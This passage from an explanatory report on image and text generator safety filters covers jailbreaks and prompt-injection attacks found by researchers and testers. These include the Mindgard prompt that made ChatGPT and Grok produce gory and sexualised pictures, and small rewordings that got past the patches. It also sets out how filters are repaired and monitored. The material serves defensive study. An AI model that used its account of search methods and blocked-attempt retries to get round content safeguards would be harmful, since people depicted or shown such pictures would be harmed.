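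Filters for text models have the same difficulty with natural wording. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested defences against forbidden requests from users and against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads. Many of the texts that got past the filters were not obviously harmful, and the filters could not have caught them without also flagging much more harmless text.

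The request must also remain clear enough for the generator to follow. Souly and colleagues found that attacks that got past a chatbot's safety training tended to make its answers worse. They repeated one attack with a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4 and got mostly empty or incoherent answers. An image generator will also usually follow a clear description better than a distorted one. A reworded request loses this advantage if it is so vague that it leaves out the forbidden part.

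Developers can also train on the attack prompts that researchers publish. An unremarkable sentence that nobody has published is less likely to be in the training data, but the same is true of any unpublished prompt, however elaborate. Kharlapenko and colleagues note that companies have often blocked the human-written prompts that used to work.

### When a search wins

A search works well when it can make many attempts and learn from each one. Nasr and colleagues gave their search program each filter's score for a text as well as the decision to block or allow it, so the program could measure whether it was getting closer even when an attempt was blocked. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters and 71% of the time against the fourth.

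A search can fail completely when it has too few successes to learn from. Kharlapenko and colleagues trained two attack programs against a local image generator with a lenient moderation threshold, and the programs reached success rates of 8.3% and 13.0%. Against the same generator with a strict threshold, both rates fell to 0%. Training the programs against the strict threshold from the start didn't help, because almost every attempt failed and they had nothing to imitate.

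An operator can make it harder to search for wording that gets past the filter by keeping the filter's scores secret and limiting how many blocked attempts an account can make. Secrecy alone isn't enough, because White Circle's program worked without any scores from the commercial systems. It used its own judge to rate the pictures they returned.

### Success for the same effort

Effort can mean requests, money, computing power or a person's time, and none of these studies measures all four for both kinds of attack. White Circle's program made 4,000 requests to each system, and its published figures imply about 36 requests per successful prompt on DALL·E 3 and about 140 on GPT-Image-2. The language model that wrote the prompts also ran on four data-centre graphics processors.

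The cost falls once the search has found something. On DALL·E 3, a successful prompt cost about 58 requests during the search for good approaches and 22 afterwards. An elaborate attack thus has a large initial cost and a smaller cost per picture afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search takes 2,500 requests to set up and then 20 per forbidden picture, while someone rewording by hand needs 70 per picture. The search pays off only for a person who wants more than

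2,500 / (70 − 20) = 50

pictures. Someone who wants a single humiliating picture of a colleague has little reason to build one, but a propagandist who needs hundreds might.

Making an attack more elaborate can also bring diminishing returns. Choi and colleagues' selection method combined four measures with tuned weights and succeeded 86.3% of the time on GPT-4o. With equal weights it still succeeded 82.1% of the time, compared with 27.9% for random choice. Tuning the weights added about ten successes in 240 requests, a small part of the gain over random choice.

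On text models, people have done better than software in at least one large test. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of tasks and defences, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The participants were credited with a task if any one of them solved it. If each of 500 people had a 1% chance on a task, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 99%. The result is a good reason to include people in a test, but it doesn't show that a typical person beats the program, or that 500 people's time is cheaper than running it.

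The second claim is plausible for someone who wants only a few pictures and can easily reword a request. It may well be false for someone who wants more pictures, and nobody can settle it until studies record people's working time as carefully as they count a program's requests.

### How many people can try

Anyone with an account can try ordinary wording in a language that the generator understands. Participants in the *Adversarial Nibbler* competition often used no particular method of attack, and most users in the Grok case didn't need to disguise their requests. Elaborate attacks often require programming skills, a budget for thousands of requests or access to a model's internals. The third claim is therefore the best supported of the four.

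The number of people can outweigh a low success rate, because

forbidden pictures = people × attempts per person × success rate per attempt.

In a hypothetical example, 100,000 users each try one reworded request and 1% succeed, producing 1,000 forbidden pictures. Fifty specialists who each make 100 attempts and succeed 15% of the time produce 750. Comparing only success rates would make the specialists look 15 times as dangerous, even though they produce fewer forbidden pictures.

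This advantage of simple attacks may not last. Mustafa and colleagues note that a small language model or a set of rules could produce the same kinds of rewording automatically. Packaging an automated search as an app would also let people use it who couldn't have written it. For now, developers should assume that far more users will reword a request by hand than run a program, and include requests written by ordinary people in every test.

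### Survival after repairs

A repair can block a known wording but fail to stop a procedure that searches for new ones. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. When they adapted the attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them. One model, trained to resist known kinds of prompt injection, had let through only 2% of attacks on a fixed test, but an adaptive search succeeded against it 96% of the time.

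This suggests that the ability to search matters more than any particular wording, plain or elaborate. A person who rewords a request after each refusal is also searching, but more slowly. In White Circle's reported retest, its adaptive program did better on OpenAI's newer image model than on the older one, which also suggests that searching matters more, although too little is known about the test to be sure.

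In the political-image study, Choi and colleagues confirmed that their attack still worked about two weeks after the main experiments, then designed countermeasures. With a check on the text, 14% to 18% of the attacks still worked, and adding an image filter lowered the success rate on GPT-4o to 11%. These results may overstate the protection, because the researchers did not adapt the attack to the countermeasures. A strict instruction to the system stopped every attempt, but in some cases it also made the system reject every harmless political request in the test, according to Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda*, a news report from January 2026.

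A developer can often block a strange character string with almost no effect on permitted requests, but blocking an ordinary sentence tends to block permitted requests that resemble it. Plain attacks may therefore survive longer, but none of these studies followed both kinds of attack through several repairs of the same filter, so the fourth claim remains untested. A developer could test it by saving successful attacks of both kinds and, after each repair, rerunning them along with new variants written by people and by a search program. If the saved attacks fail but the variants still succeed, the filter has learned to block the saved examples but not other requests for the same harmful content.

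## Repairing the filter after release

When someone reports a prompt that got past a filter, the quickest repair is to block that prompt. The filter missed the prompt because it had learned the signs of typical violations, and blocking it repeats this error by adding only the signs of one more example. In the earlier notation, *s* rises for the reported text but stays low for similar texts with the same *h*.

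In 2024, Shane Jones, an AI engineer at Microsoft, warned publicly that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, produced sexual and violent pictures and ignored copyright. Microsoft then blocked some specific requests, but others still produced violent scenes and Disney characters, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). ForkLog's *Microsoft Moderates Copilot Requests* reports that the blocked phrases included the slogans of both sides in the American abortion debate. The filter could therefore refuse a student who wanted a picture of a peaceful rally.

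### The ChatGPT case of June 2026

In May 2026, Mindgard, a British company that sells security testing for AI systems, told OpenAI that a slightly altered version of a popular joke prompt made ChatGPT draw gory and sexualised pictures. The BBC made the case public in June. According to Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026), which summarises the BBC's report, the prompt specified no subject matter. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, called it "perfectly innocent-looking".

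OpenAI first sent an automated reply. Mindgard's researchers believe the company later tried to block the prompt, but minor changes got around the block, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt", but the researchers found that further small changes still worked. The phrase "this type of prompt" suggests that OpenAI was trying to block more than one wording. If so, its safeguards covered too few variations.

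An earlier repair had also been incomplete. According to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026), the company found in January that ChatGPT could produce sexualised pictures of real people, and reported the fault to OpenAI on the 28th. OpenAI said it had fixed the fault, but the researchers told the BBC that another method still worked.

Mindgard benefits commercially from findings like these, but the BBC reviewed some of the pictures itself, so there is little doubt that ChatGPT produced them. The news reports don't give the number of attempts, so the miss rate after the repair could be 2% or 60%.

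In July, Mindgard said the same prompt also worked on Grok. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Grok repeatedly refused the prompt when Axios journalists tried it, and that Mindgard said repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Both accounts can be true, because if each attempt has a 5% chance of success, there is about a 60% chance that ten independent attempts will all fail. So a developer who reruns a reported prompt a few times and sees only refusals has little evidence that the filter has been repaired.

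### When the text states no harmful intent

A reworded request still describes a forbidden picture, so a better prompt filter could in principle recognise it. According to Mindgard, however, the June prompt described no such picture and the generator added the violence, so a filter that reads only the text had almost nothing to learn from. A filter trained to block such prompts would also block people who wanted the original joke. Some people who receive a gruesome picture this way never wanted one, so the operator shouldn't count it against their accounts.

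OpenAI told the press that part of the problem was that some prompts referred to an attached picture when the user had not attached one. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI was working on a different repair, in which ChatGPT would ask for the missing picture instead of generating something. The system can check whether a file is attached however the user words the request, without judging harm or intent. But this repair addresses only part of the problem, because a generator can fill other gaps in a request with violence too.

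The image filter needs its own repair, because the blood, nudity and tied-up woman were visible in the finished pictures whatever the prompt said. Malwarebytes points out that OpenAI's documentation describes checks on both the request and the finished picture, and that neither stopped Mindgard's prompt. One possible reason is that OpenAI's guidance, which forbids extreme gore, makes exceptions for contexts such as science, history, news or art. ChatGPT's title for one of the pictures described it as a crime scene, which a safety reasoning model might have treated as a permitted context, although OpenAI has not said so. A stricter policy would make these exceptions only if the user's request supplies the context.

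Developers can also retrain the generator so that it is less likely to fill gaps with harmful content. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports that training an image generator on nudity prompts alone also reduced other kinds of inappropriate content. This is encouraging for narrow repairs, but the result comes from retraining a generator and gives little evidence about whether a filter would generalise as well.

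Another option is to edit an unsafe picture step by step until it meets the safety requirements, as *SafeEditor* (2025) does. This suits a user who asked for something harmless and got gore, but it is a poor choice when someone is trying to obtain a forbidden picture, because each edited result gives that person another hint about where the limit is.

### Repairing the class

A repair that covers more than the reported prompt takes several steps:

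1. Block the reported wording immediately if people are using it, but give the block an expiry date so that nobody mistakes it for the repair.
2. Rerun the prompt many times and record what each layer decided. Then describe the class of failure in a sentence that would let a colleague recognise a new case. "Prompts that contain this phrase" is too narrow.
3. Write variants of several kinds, and check the resulting pictures to confirm that the variants really are violations. Set aside one or more whole kinds before anyone changes the filter.
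4. Add permitted requests that match the violating ones (hard negatives).
5. Retrain the classifier that failed, or rewrite the policy if a safety reasoning model made the mistake.
6. Test the repaired system on the variants set aside, on the old fixed test set and on everyday requests, with limits that the team chose beforehand.
7. Release the repair to a small share of users first and watch the false block rate.

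In a made-up example, a team receives one reported prompt and writes 200 variants of it, 40 each of five kinds. The team uses three kinds to repair the filter and keeps the other two, 80 variants in all, to test it. It also collects 200 permitted requests that resemble the reported prompt and 10,000 everyday requests that it doesn't use in the repair.

| Repair | Reported prompt | Held-out variants missed | Look-alikes blocked | Everyday requests blocked |
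|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Missed | 68 of 80 | 6 of 200 | 40 of 10,000 |
| Block the exact wording | Blocked | 68 of 80 | 6 of 200 | 40 of 10,000 |
| Train on the prompt and close copies | Blocked | 60 of 80 | 14 of 200 | 45 of 10,000 |
| Train on three kinds of variant | Blocked | 14 of 80 | 90 of 200 | 130 of 10,000 |
| The same, plus matching permitted requests | Blocked | 18 of 80 | 10 of 200 | 48 of 10,000 |

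All four repairs stop the reported prompt, so testing only that prompt cannot distinguish between them. Blocking the exact wording still misses 85% of the held-out variants, and training on close copies misses 75%. Training on three kinds of variant without permitted examples gives the lowest miss rate, but it also blocks 45% of the look-alikes, because the filter has learned to block the whole style of request. Compared with that repair, the last one misses four more variants but blocks 80 fewer look-alikes.

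Even after the last repair, the filter still has 18 misses. If 16 of them belong to one of the two held-out kinds, the miss rate is 40% for that kind and 5% for the other. The team should also repair the filter for the kind with the higher miss rate, then write new variants for the next test.

### How much a few examples can teach

Research on chatbots suggests that a filter can learn a class of attack from very few examples if the developer generates many variants of them. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave the defender as few as one successful example of each of six known strategies for getting past a chatbot's safeguards. A language model then wrote about 1,000 variants per strategy, applying the same approach to other forbidden requests. The researchers compared five ways of using these examples, including retraining the prompt filter and having a language model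 write text patterns to block.

The retrained filter worked best. With one example per strategy, it reduced the attack success rate, averaged over three chatbots, by 99.6% on new attacks of the same form and by 93.6% on altered forms it had not seen. Most of the benefit came from the generated variants, which lowered the average success rate from 12% with none to about 1.3% with the full number. The text patterns also worked well on attacks of the same form but lost much more of their effect on altered ones, as one would expect of a repair tied to wording.

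After a 93.6% reduction, an attack that used to succeed 30% of the time would still succeed about 1.9% of the time, which may be enough for someone who keeps trying.

The effect on permitted requests is less certain. Peng and colleagues found only a small rise in refusals, but they measured it on ordinary chatbot queries from which other software had already removed inappropriate content, so few can have closely resembled violations. The filter had also been trained on queries from the same collection, which the researchers acknowledge probably helped. A developer who copies the method should also test it on permitted requests that closely resemble violations.

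*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the security company Sangfor repairs a text filter that guards its customers' chatbots. Staff confirm each failure and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half permitted, and other programs check the labels.

How the system writes these examples depends on the failure. If the form is new, such as a request in classical Chinese, the system rewrites both harmful and harmless requests in that form, so that the filter doesn't learn to treat the form itself as a violation. If the subject is new, such as help with gambling, every permitted example is a hard negative on the same subject.

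The system retrains the filter from its original base model on the examples kept from every repair, which keeps a new repair from undoing earlier ones. The new version goes into use only if its F1 score reaches 95 on the new failure and falls by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. After two failed attempts, people take over. A repair takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when people did most of the work.

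The results for two of the repairs show why a team has to measure both kinds of error:

| Requests | Filter | Harmful requests caught | Permitted requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | Before any repair | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| Help with gambling | After the repair | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| Role-play | Before any repair | 97.4% | 66.9% |
| Role-play | After the repair | 97.7% | 1.7% |

The original filter caught nearly all the harmful role-play requests because it blocked most role-play requests, including harmless ones. A team that checked only for harmful requests the filter had missed would have seen no need to repair it.

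Between April and June 2026, the system closed 14 of 15 new failures by this standard. The exception was an attack in a language that the example-writing models handled poorly. Ming and colleagues include Sangfor staff, so the company was largely assessing its own product. They also tested the filter on three attacks that outside researchers had published. After the last repair, its F1 scores were 92 to 97 on these attacks, slightly below the 96 to 98 on the corresponding attacks from Sangfor's traffic. But these test sets were fixed, and an adaptive test of the repaired filter might find many more failures.

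Neither study involved pictures. An image team could write variants of a request just as quickly, but it would have to generate and judge a picture for each one. This method would be especially hard to apply to the June case because the harmful and permitted texts could be identical, so the examples would have to be pictures or requests paired with pictures.

Peng and colleagues also warn that fast repairs are not enough where a single output can do serious harm. Such repairs work better when each failure does little damage and the developer has time to respond, as when a generator sometimes draws a trademarked character. If a generator undresses people in photographs, the first picture may reach the victim's colleagues before anyone repairs the filter.

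### Finding the next failure

A repair can start only after someone notices the failure. Operators have three main ways of finding out, and they can also withdraw a feature while they work on it:

| Measure | What it can detect | What it tends to miss | Cost to privacy or legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account-level monitoring | Repeated attempts, especially after a block | A single success, or attempts spread over several accounts | The operator stores and reviews private requests and pictures |
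| User reports | False blocks, and pictures that upset the user | Forbidden pictures that the user wanted | Low, though the reporter may have to share a private conversation |
| Outside testing | Kinds of failure that staff did not think of | How often ordinary users encounter them | Little for users, but testers have to look at disturbing pictures |
| Withdrawal of a feature | Nothing | – | Everyone loses the feature, including people who used it properly |

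Automatic monitoring often looks for unusual requests, which doesn't help with harmful ones that look ordinary. Ming and colleagues compared their system with one that retrains itself when it detects unusual input. The self-retraining system never reacted to two new kinds of misinformation because the requests looked normal. Sangfor learned of such gaps mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed the filter was letting through requests for help with gambling. The company has since added a check for requests whose meaning is far from anything in the training data, but staff see them only when at least 30 similar ones accumulate. Requests from a man making sexualised pictures of one former partner would probably never reach that threshold.

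Account-level monitoring can catch him if he keeps trying after a block, but it can also catch people who did nothing wrong. Suppose an operator reviews every account with three or more blocks in a day, the filter wrongly blocks 1% of permitted requests, and a typical user makes 20 permitted requests a day. If the errors are independent, about 0.1% of these users will reach three blocks by chance each day, or 1,000 in every million. In practice the errors would cluster on people whose legitimate work resembles a violation, such as medical illustrators, so the operator would review the same people repeatedly.

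Some monitoring affects every user. In a letter to a US senator, OpenAI wrote that it compares all uploaded pictures with the hashes of NCMEC's Take It Down programme, unless a customer meets strict requirements for an exemption. Comparing hashes intrudes less than having a person look at the pictures, but it still means scanning everyone's uploads to find a few matches, and it does not cover exempt customers.

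OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card described broader online and offline monitoring in April, a month before Mindgard's report. This timing doesn't prove that the monitoring failed. OpenAI's June statement refers to "investigating this trend", so the company may have seen the prompt spreading, but it has not said when it first noticed.

User reports are easy to collect and are one of the few ways to learn about false blocks. In 2024, Microsoft invited users to report errors when it notified them of a block. An operator could add the confirmed errors to its hard negatives. Reports are much less useful for finding missed violations, because a person who wanted the forbidden picture has no reason to complain, and the person it shows may not know it exists.

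Outside testers found the June failure, but OpenAI first sent an automated reply and took further action only after a journalist called. A reporting channel therefore needs someone who can reproduce a failure and start a repair. Finding these failures can also be hard on testers. Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the fault, said some of the pictures left him "shaken, and in tears".

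Outsiders also have no good way to check whether the June repair has held. In OpenAI's September test, violence and gore prompts produced too few visible violations to show a real difference between the models, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the prompts included variants of Mindgard's prompts. OpenAI could show whether the repair has held by publishing the miss rate on variants its engineers did not use for the repair.

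Withdrawing a feature is the only one of these measures that protects people before anyone understands why the filter failed. An operator could withdraw only part of the feature, such as edits of photographs of people, and leave landscapes and drawings available while it repairs the filter. X instead limited image generation to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make a harmful request but did not block the request itself. The case for withdrawal is strongest where one picture can do lasting harm and reworded prompts that were not used in the repair still get through, even if the reported prompt no longer works.
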